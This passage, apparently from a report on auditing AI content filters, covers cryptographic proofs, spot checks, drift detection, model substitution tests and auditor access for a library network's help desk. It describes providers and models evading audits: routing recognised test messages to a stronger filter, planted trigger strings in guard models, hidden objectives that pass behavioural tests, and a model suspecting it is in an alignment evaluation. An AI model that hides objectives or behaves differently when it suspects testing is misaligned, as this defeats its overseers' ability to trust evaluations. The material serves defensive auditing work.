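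Sable in its current form does not suit a secret filter, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal closed weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token.

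Both systems also require the provider to change how it computes. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the result depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds them. A proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinarily generated replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. This should matter less for a filter than for a chatbot, because a filter such as Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token rather than in a long reply. The libraries would still need to test the whole-number version, because that is the version the proof covers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove the problem by checking each operation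 against permitted rounding errors, so that the provider can keep using its usual arithmetic.

The main advantage over a TEE is that the library doesn't need to trust Amazon, Intel or NVIDIA, but it must still trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound and to build a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof.

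A TEE adds much less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof, and it can also protect readers' privacy. Proof-of-Guardrail added about 30% to the time of a filter check, whereas FlashProve took 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. A zero-knowledge proof hides the provider's weights from the library but not the pupil's question from the provider, which could keep a copy of everything it filters and still produce valid proofs. A valid proof also does not show how large a model effectively is (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*), so a library that pays extra for a big filter cannot use the proof to confirm that it got one.

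### Checking 300 requests instead of all of them

The computation needed for a proof matters less if the provider has to produce only a few. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving a model's benchmark results once, then issuing occasional challenges to check that the model in service has the same weights. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* that participants considered it technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which model version is running.

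Suppose the provider skips the committed filter on a share q of requests, perhaps to save money. The libraries pick n requests at random and demand a proof for each. A single check misses the cheating with probability 1 − q, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a provider cheats on q = 1% of requests and n = 300 requests are checked, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For the same chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, 29 checks are enough, while one that cheats on 0.1% requires 2,995. The number of checks needed depends on q and barely on the total number of requests, so checking 300 proofs gives about the same chance of catching cheating among a million requests as among 10,000.

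The provider first takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would then take about 47 minutes on one H100. The libraries would download 5.6 gigabytes of proofs and need an hour and 45 minutes to check them on a single processor thread.

The 95% figure depends mainly on the provider not knowing in advance which requests the libraries will check. If it knew, it could run the committed filter on those 300 and skip it on all the others, and the chance of catching it would be zero. The libraries should therefore draw the sample after the replies have arrived. Gong and colleagues note that a provider can produce a proof later by rerunning the same deterministic computation. The provider also has to sign each reply when it sends it, or it could later claim that the library had altered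 the text.

A missing proof also has to count as a failure. If a provider cheats on 1% of requests, about three of the 300 will probably be ones it cheated on. If the contract excuses up to three missing proofs for technical faults, the provider can withhold the proofs for those requests, and the chance of catching it drops from 95% to about 35%.

The libraries also have to sample where they suspect a problem. Suppose the provider uses a stricter, undeclared filter on half of the 200 monthly questions about wars and persecutions. Those 100 requests are 1% of the desk's 10,000, so the libraries would need 300 checks across all requests for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Six checks among the 200 history questions would give a chance of more than 98%.

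The proof covers only the filter's verdict, not what the rest of the service did with it, so staff need to compare the verdict with the service's response. If the proven verdict on the pupil's question is "safe" but the pupil got an apology instead of an answer, something other than the committed filter blocked the question.

### Proofs about training

A provider could also prove how it trained the filter. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for this called ZkAudit. The provider first commits to every training example. Public random numbers then fix the order in which training uses the examples, and the provider publishes a proof for each training step and a commitment to the final weights. A user can then submit an audit function, which can be any exact calculation on the data and weights. The provider returns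 the result with a proof that it came from the committed data and model.

For the libraries, F might count the training examples that mention a massacre and report what share were labeled "unsafe". That share could explain why the filter blocks history questions, and the examples would stay private.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested image classifiers and a small film recommender. One audit checked whether the recommender ranked a film suspiciously low compared with a random sample of others. Estimating the film's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Narrowing that to 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 training images against a rightsholder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which retrained the recommender to see what would have changed, cost $8,456.

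These models are tiny by current standards, and proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. A later paper, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), presents a proof of training for large language models. ZkAudit also reveals the architecture and does not protect against poisoned data. If someone planted mislabelled history questions in the training set, the developer could still truthfully prove that it had trained on them.

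### An auditor in a box

ZkAudit works only for questions that can be written as an exact calculation. Much of what the libraries might want to know, such as whether the provider knew in March that its filter was blocking searches about massacres, is in complaint tickets, incident reports and e-mails. The proposed "auditor in a box" is meant for such records. An open-weight language model runs inside a TEE, reads the confidential documents there and releases only a finding in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

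The two sides first sign a plan that lists the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted output. The provider then encrypts its records for the trusted execution environment (TEE), and attestation confirms that the signed plan ran. If a final step of ordinary code allows only a yes or no as output, each run reveals at most one bit, whatever the model does. Weekly runs would then reveal at most 52 bits a year. A working demonstration exists, but it lets anyone sign in as either party, and no hostile party has yet tried to break it.

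A one-bit answer limits leaks, but a single error by the model can make it wrong. Suppose the box reads 10,000 records to check whether any of them shows that the provider ignored a complaint, and the model wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 1,000. It would produce about ten false alarms, so the answer would almost certainly be "yes" even if the provider did nothing wrong. The hardware would still sign that answer. Asking for a count would help, but it would reveal a little more.

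The proposal lets the provider appeal in such cases by submitting missing context or a second question, which the box evaluates under the signed rules. A public record of rejected appeals exposes anyone who keeps trying new wordings until one works. Appeals may resolve many false alarms, but they do not correct a wrong "no", because the provider has no reason to appeal it and the libraries cannot see the records that would show the mistake.

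A dishonest provider could also try to get a wrong "no". Because the model is public, the provider can test sentences on its own copy until it finds one that produces this answer when added to a record. Choosing at random among several models when the run starts would make this harder. Leaving out the damaging records is easier, since the box reads only what it receives. The proposal therefore still needs a human auditor with broad access to the company, who finds out which records exist and returns regularly to check that they all reach the box.

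That auditor could also help choose the questions. Because both sides sign the plan, the provider can refuse any question it dislikes, and a library network with little bargaining power may spend a year getting truthful answers only to harmless questions. ZkAudit has the same weakness, since a developer can decline to run an audit function. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on the test without the provider. This gives the provider less influence over the test, but it can still refuse to upload its model unless a law or contract requires it to.

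### Tests, standards and reasons to act

In all of these schemes, people have to supply the test because the cryptography doesn't provide one. A provider could prove that its filter rarely blocks harmless messages in a test set with hardly any history questions. The libraries would need to write a test that includes history questions, and the provider would need to accept it.

They would also need to agree on what counts as passing. The *Attestable Audits* prototype measured a toxic reply rate of 2.4%, but the protocol does not determine whether that rate is acceptable for a library used by children. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits as an open technical problem and cautions that solving every problem on its list would not solve AI governance.

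Someone must also have a reason to act on the result, because without a penalty the provider can fail the spot check and keep skipping the filter. If skipping it saves the provider $1,000 a month and the libraries have a 95% chance of noticing, a penalty of a little over $1,050 for each month of cheating makes it unprofitable.

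## Testing a provider's mechanism from outside

The proofs and sealed audits described so far need the provider's cooperation, but sending test messages does not. Anyone who can use the help desk can send it a few thousand questions and record which ones the filter blocks. How much the libraries can conclude from the results depends largely on statistics.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the libraries pick n harmless questions at random from those that readers have asked, send them to the help desk, and find that the filter blocks none. If the filter wrongly blocks a share p of such questions, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

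(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 clean tests the bound is 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%), and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

If the failure rate is at most 0.1%, a help desk that gets 10,000 harmless questions a month would wrongly block at most 10 of them. A provider that handles a million requests a day could have up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the provider would need three million tests without a failure.

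The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The libraries would learn little more from sending 3,000 rewordings of one question about opening hours than from sending it once. The bound also applies only to the whole mix of questions. As with the spot checks, history questions need their own sample, because a random 3,000 questions might include only 60 about history, and 60 clean results give a bound of 5%.

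### People who search for a way through

Random tests are a much weaker guide to how well the filter stops people who are trying to get past it. Suppose that one phrasing in 10,000 gets a harmful request through. A random test of 3,000 phrasings has a 74% chance of missing every one that works. Someone with a program that tries 10,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it. For someone who has found one, the filter's failure rate is close to 100%, even though the libraries' test found no failures and their bound of 0.1% was correct.

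Real attackers do better than this because they start from methods that worked on other systems and adjust them after each refusal, so testers have to do the same. Finding a weakness proves that it exists, but failing to find one is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the testers were and how long they tried. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for how long its experts took to defeat a system's safeguards are therefore more informative than a pass rate would have been.

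### Watching for silent changes

A test shows how the filter behaved on the day of the test. Providers update their systems, and changes can also go live without the provider's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

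The obvious way to notice a change is to repeat the test and compare the results. Suppose the filter's recall falls from p₁ to p₂. The number of harmful messages the libraries need in each round is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 messages a round. The libraries' local test had only 50 harmful messages, so it would detect such a fall about one time in five. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take more than 25,000 messages a round.

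Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the libraries test every month at the 5% level, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. After an alarm, they should test again before complaining to the provider.

A tester who sends exactly the same messages each time can detect a change with far fewer messages. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, a single different verdict shows that something has changed, even if recall has not. Messages that score close to the threshold are the most useful, because a small change can reverse their verdicts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies a similar idea to chat models. Its method finds "border inputs", on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output, and sends them repeatedly. This cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method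 that uses only the output text.

Chauvin and colleagues found an even cheaper method for services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, partly because the service processes each request alongside others, so the method averages many readings and checks whether the averages have changed more than chance would explain. Checking every hour costs about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing, a method that compares longer replies.

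The team monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes, and some may be due to new hardware or software rather than a new model.

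Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned log probabilities. But a hosted moderation service that returns a score for each category gives the libraries something similar. They could send the pupil's question every hour and plot the score for violence. A sudden jump would show when the filter had changed, though not whether it had become better or worse. If the provider changed only its undisclosed threshold, the score would stay the same, so the libraries would also need to record whether the service flagged the question.

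### Which model is answering

A library that rents access to a named open-weight model can compare the service's replies with those from its own copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same source.

The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a local copy of the model, several times each, because the replies vary. The test then counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the statistic is

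average matches within the local pile + average matches within the service's pile − 2 × average matches between the piles.

The maximum mean discrepancy measures how much two sets of replies differ. Suppose two local replies match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match at 12, and a local reply and a service reply match at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To test whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the replies into two new sets many times and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

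With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The alterations included watermarks and compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

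A failed test does not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model or handled a setting incorrectly. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how five main kinds of test perform when the provider is trying to avoid detection.

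| Test | What they found | How a provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family, but gave its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time | Instruct it to claim another identity |
| Train a classifier to recognise its style | About 50% accuracy at telling compressed models from originals, no better than guessing | Use a compressed version |
| Model Equality Testing | No better than chance when 20% of replies came from a compressed model | Send only some requests to the substitute |
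| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a knowledge test, and a compressed version 77.8% | Recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare log probabilities | The strongest signal, but readings vary between machines | Stop returning them |

Comparing the text of replies did not work either. Even with random sampling switched off, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the model in 100 queries. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based test works reliably against a determined provider, and recommended trusted execution environments (TEEs). In their trial on an H100 chip, a TEE reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once.

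Later researchers focused on providers that substitute only some replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from the service among replies from a local copy of the model. If both come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test detected partial substitution better than earlier methods.

But text from honest providers also varies, because they choose different sampling settings and may add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, set its alarm threshold high enough to allow for this variation. With 200 requests at that threshold, its adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected a provider that substituted 10% of replies.

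API-TAIL's own method measures how surprising each reply would be coming from the claimed model. After adjusting for differences that affect the whole batch, such as a higher sampling temperature, it counts the replies that still look out of place. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 endpoints that the company had classed as honest, mainly based on the providers' own descriptions. In one setting, with replies of ordinary length, it never detected 10% substitution by an older version of the same model, and it detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

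Fraud may be easier to find among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. They identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that an endpoint that passes may serve a different model the next day.

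Most of these methods compare long replies, but a guard model such as Llama Guard may answer only "safe". The libraries would need to send many more messages to learn as much from such short answers, preferably messages close to the filter's threshold. If the provider keeps the filter secret, the libraries have no copy of it to compare with the service, so they can only compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

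### When the provider or the model recognises the test

A provider that knows which messages are tests can treat them differently. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) models a platform that shows one model to its users and another to the auditor. The provider may not need a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit for unequal treatment. Suppose an auditor sends 100 harmless questions in English and 100 in Farsi, and accepts a difference of up to 5 percentage points between the rates at which the filter blocks them. If the filter blocks 5 in English and 15 in Farsi, the provider can pass by changing 5 of the 200 verdicts.

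A provider that recognises most of the test messages can hide a weaker filter almost as well as one that recognises all of them. Suppose the provider switches to a cheaper filter, and recall for ordinary users falls from 80% to 60%. The libraries would normally need about 80 harmful messages in each round to notice the fall. If the provider recognises four out of five test messages and sends those to the old filter, the libraries measure a recall of 76% and need about 1,700 messages in each round to notice any fall.

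The libraries can make their tests harder to recognize by sending them through the help desk, mixed with readers' questions and spread over the month. They should write new messages as well as repeat old ones, since a provider can store its answers to anything it has seen before. They can also compare the answers an official auditor and an ordinary reader get to the same question. A provider that knows the library network runs tests could still run a better filter for the whole network. The libraries' results would then be accurate for their own readers but misleading for anyone else who relied on them.

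The model may also recognise a test without any help from the provider. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere when the model suspects it is being tested, even though it may not act differently as a result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. This is probably a smaller problem for a guard model that sorts single messages than for an AI agent, which sees much more of its surroundings.

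### Claims that clean tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some safety claims are out of reach of this kind of testing altogether. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden objectives or tendencies that could lead to loss of control. Their examples include the EU's AI Act and SB-53, a 2025 California law on advanced models.
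2. The evidence that these texts accept comes mainly from behavioural tests and developers' own documents.
3. Behavioural tests record only what a model does during the test.
4. A model that hides an objective during tests can leave the same record as a model that has no such objective.
5. Clean tests, however many, therefore cannot show that the objective is absent.

Most depends on the fourth step. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass every test, 3,000 clean results leave the auditor's estimate at 10%. If it would reveal its objective once in 1,000 tests on average, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, and the estimate should fall to about 0.6%. Testing is therefore useless only if the model hides its objective almost perfectly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control,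 told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for very long-term goals. Mallen also said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested.

The same reasoning applies to a filter with a hidden fault. Suppose someone tampered with a guard model's training so that it passes any message containing a particular string of 20 random characters. The libraries could send millions of ordinary messages without including that string. They could show that the filter catches 80% of harmful messages in normal use, but they couldn't rule out a hidden string that bypasses it.

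Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural testing is often adequate for showing that a model has some ability, and for claims that a tester can break down into measurable parts, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified inputs. They cite AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, as the best example of matching claims to tests. Most of what the libraries want to know can be measured this way, including whether the filter blocks fewer than 1 in 100 harmless questions and whether it works as well in Farsi as in English.

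One objection is that aviation and medicine also rely on testing, combined with a structured argument that the product is safe. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI fails, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. For the hardest claims, they want evidence from inside the model, which requires deeper access than outsiders have. They concede that such evidence might prove just as fragile. If it does, they think laws should demand less ambitious claims.

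Their first premise is also open to question. They checked only four of the 21 entries in their inventory of laws and guidelines against the original texts. They also acknowledge that many of these texts may be meant to require a documented process rather than proof of the result. If so, the laws require less than the paper's title suggests, but a developer's compliance still wouldn't prove that its model has no hidden objectives.

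### Permission to test

A library that sends 290 harmful messages every month looks a lot like someone trying to misuse the service. The provider's monitoring may flag the account, and its terms may forbid the test.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of popular services prohibited much of the research that had exposed their weaknesses, including attempts to get past safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of a way to appeal at only three of the seven companies.

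They also described less visible effects, drawing on informal discussions among researchers rather than a survey. Some researchers chose less sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to study Meta's Llama models, because running a downloaded model doesn't require an account that can be suspended. Research on those models does not show how well the safeguards of closed services work.

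The proposed remedy was a safe harbour, a promise to protect researchers who follow agreed rules. The legal part is a company's promise not to sue people for good-faith research. The technical part is a promise not to penalise their accounts, and to restore access if the company does so by mistake. In return, researchers avoid harming users, respect privacy and report weaknesses promptly, usually keeping the details confidential for up to 90 days. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, so that companies would not choose who tests their systems. The legal promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, because governments decide whether to bring those.

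In response to an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". They welcomed the change but found its scope somewhat ambiguous. A librarian who tests a filter for a public library may not be doing either kind of research.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, introduced a standard promise for organisations to make to AI researchers. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) names no organisation that had adopted it. The promise covers only systems that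 the adopting organisation owns or controls, so if the libraries' vendor signed up but rented its filter from a cloud company, the filter might not be covered.

Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, bans sustained and needless cruelty towards the company's models. Anthropic says the ban does not apply to "model testing and research", according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. This exemption applies only to the cruelty ban and does not give researchers general permission to test safeguards. The policy also covers people who use Claude through another organisation's product. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that a business with a Claude-based chatbot may be exposed to the conduct of its users. A library with a Claude-based help desk could be in the same position if an outside researcher tested it without telling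 the staff.

Automated enforcement can also stop work that a company says it allows. In November 2026, a user claimed that OpenAI had banned their account after they used its coding tool to study the software in Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that such blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. This is one person's claim and did not involve testing an AI system, but a monthly batch of harmful test messages could trigger the same kind of enforcement.

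Unlike most independent researchers, paying customers can negotiate for permission to test. The libraries could ask for a contract clause that lets them send harmful and harmless test messages and publish the results, and that protects the help desk's account during testing. The clause should not require them to announce each test in advance, and it should bind every company whose filter handles the messages. In the Ex Libris case, permission from the software vendor alone would not have covered the cloud company that apparently ran the filter.

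## What an appointed auditor may see and say

The libraries' own tests can show what a filter does to readers, but not why. The cause may be a threshold, a badly labelled set of training examples or a complaint that the provider's staff closed without reading. No provider will let every customer inspect all of that, so the usual compromise is delegated inspection, in which a few outsiders see the confidential material and everyone else reads their report. Shareholders rely on the same arrangement when they read an auditor's opinion on accounts they will never see.

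A library that reads an appointed auditor's report depends on terms it did not help negotiate. Those terms determine what the auditor could examine and publish, and a clean report may be worth little if they narrowly limited either.

### How much an auditor needs to see

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which Cen and Alur recommend as the minimum for every auditor.

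Casper and colleagues point out that testers who see only inputs and outputs tend to miss hidden triggers and unusual attacks. An auditor with access to the weights can search for failures more systematically and can retrain a copy of the model to look for dormant abilities. An auditor with the documents and training data can trace a fault to the decision that caused it. An auditor of the libraries' filter might find, for example, that the people who labelled the training examples marked almost every mention of a massacre as violent.

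Cen and Alur prefer black-box evidence because it is clearly evidence about the system. If the filter blocks 100 of 200 history questions, nobody can dispute that the filter did it. An odd pattern in the weights or a careless internal memo, however, may never have affected a reader. The same test works on any filter, whatever is inside, and still works after the provider rebuilds it. It costs less than a deeper audit and exposes fewer trade secrets.

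To decide how much further access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The test begins with a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof, as in law. Suppose the provider promises that its filter blocks at most 1% of harmless questions, and an auditor sends 300 of them, chosen at random, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If the auditor presumes that the provider keeps its promise, the auditor needs 7 blocked questions to show otherwise, because a filter with a true rate of 1% would block 7 or more only about 3% of the time. If the auditor presumes that the provider breaks its promise, the filter must block none of the 300 to show otherwise, because a filter with a true rate of 1% would block none about 5% of the time. With 1 to 6 blocked questions, the provider therefore passes under the first presumption and fails under the second.

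The auditor can shrink that undecided range by sending more questions. Access to the filter's scores may also help, since a score carries more information than a yes or no. But more questions cannot settle every claim. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, and may not provide what a court would need.

Both papers treat black-box access as the minimum and accept that some findings require more, but they differ on how often. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the public expects a high level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think that full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. For the libraries, it seems most sensible to match the auditor's access to the claim being checked. An auditor can check "we block fewer than 1 in 100 harmless questions" from outside, but has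 to read the complaint tickets to check "we did not know about the fault before March".

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that term in detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels to make it more specific. Each level includes everything in the one before.

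| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What evaluators can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and a switch for the filters | Subjects covered in training, standing instructions, a list of safeguards with performance figures | At least 20 business days | Whether the system has obvious weaknesses |
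| AL2 | Log probabilities, the filters' own responses, and the ability to retrain the model on chosen data | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | How the safeguards hold up under targeted, repeated testing |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Filter thresholds, safety training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Whether the company's reported results are right, and what the model can do at its limit |

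Charnock and colleagues classify AL1 as black-box access, but it gives an evaluator a switch for the filters, which Singley lacked at the search box. The evaluator can submit the pupil's question with the filters on and again with them off. If an answer appears only when they are off, the filters stopped it. At AL2 the evaluator could also see which filter was triggered, and whether the question or the answer triggered it. At AL3 the evaluator could read the filter's threshold and test the filter separately on thousands of history questions.

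Deeper access is riskier for the company. Evaluators could leak the weaknesses they find, and someone who can see log probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators run tests without copying the model. They think AL2 is clearly feasible. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

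An access level describes what the evaluators received. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on their conclusion. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company deceived them about anything significant. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

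Suppose the provider removes the history questions from a log of blocked messages before giving it to an auditor. At AAL-1 the auditor might correctly calculate an error rate from the doctored log and publish it in good faith. At AAL-2 the auditor might notice that the log does not match the complaint tickets. Only at AAL-4 could the libraries rule out tampering with the log.

Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But the paper's scale makes it harder to oversell an audit, because auditors must state how much they took on trust.

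### Short testing windows and the GPT-5.5 case

The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get much less. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. In that time a team can run its existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A longer window requires the company to assign staff to supervise and may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators have tested a version nobody will use.

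A simple calculation shows how much the extra weeks matter. Suppose a weakness takes a team 10 working days to find on average, and the team is equally likely to find it on any day. The chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/10),

which is 39% for a 5-day test and 86% for a 20-day test. A reader who thought beforehand that the weakness was as likely to exist as not should still put it at 38% after a clean 5-day test. After a clean 20-day test the figure drops to 12%. "The evaluators found no serious weakness" would be a true sentence in both reports.

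Companies sometimes offer a written assurance instead of information. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An assurance like this could alert evaluators to a mistake, but readers cannot check it.

The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It could not verify the final configuration, so its finding applies only to the version of the safeguards it tested.

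A library whose help desk ran on GPT-5.5 would know from the Institute's report that the safeguards had a serious gap when they were tested, but not whether the final safeguards had the same gap. If the library had believed that OpenAI had a 70% chance of closing such a gap before release, the report would give it no reason to raise that estimate to 90% or lower it to 30%. OpenAI's own account of its safeguards might justify a change, but then the library would be relying on the provider again.

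A second test could have settled part of this. Trying a known attack on the final version is quick and shows whether that attack still works. Looking for a new attack takes as long as before, and a few more hours without success would be weak evidence that none remains, since the next weakness may be harder to find. A commitment to the tested configuration, like the one described for secret filters, would also help, because outsiders could then at least tell whether the released configuration was the same.

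The six-hour figure depends on the testers as much as on the system, and the finding doesn't apply to harmless questions like the pupil's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Evaluators can examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

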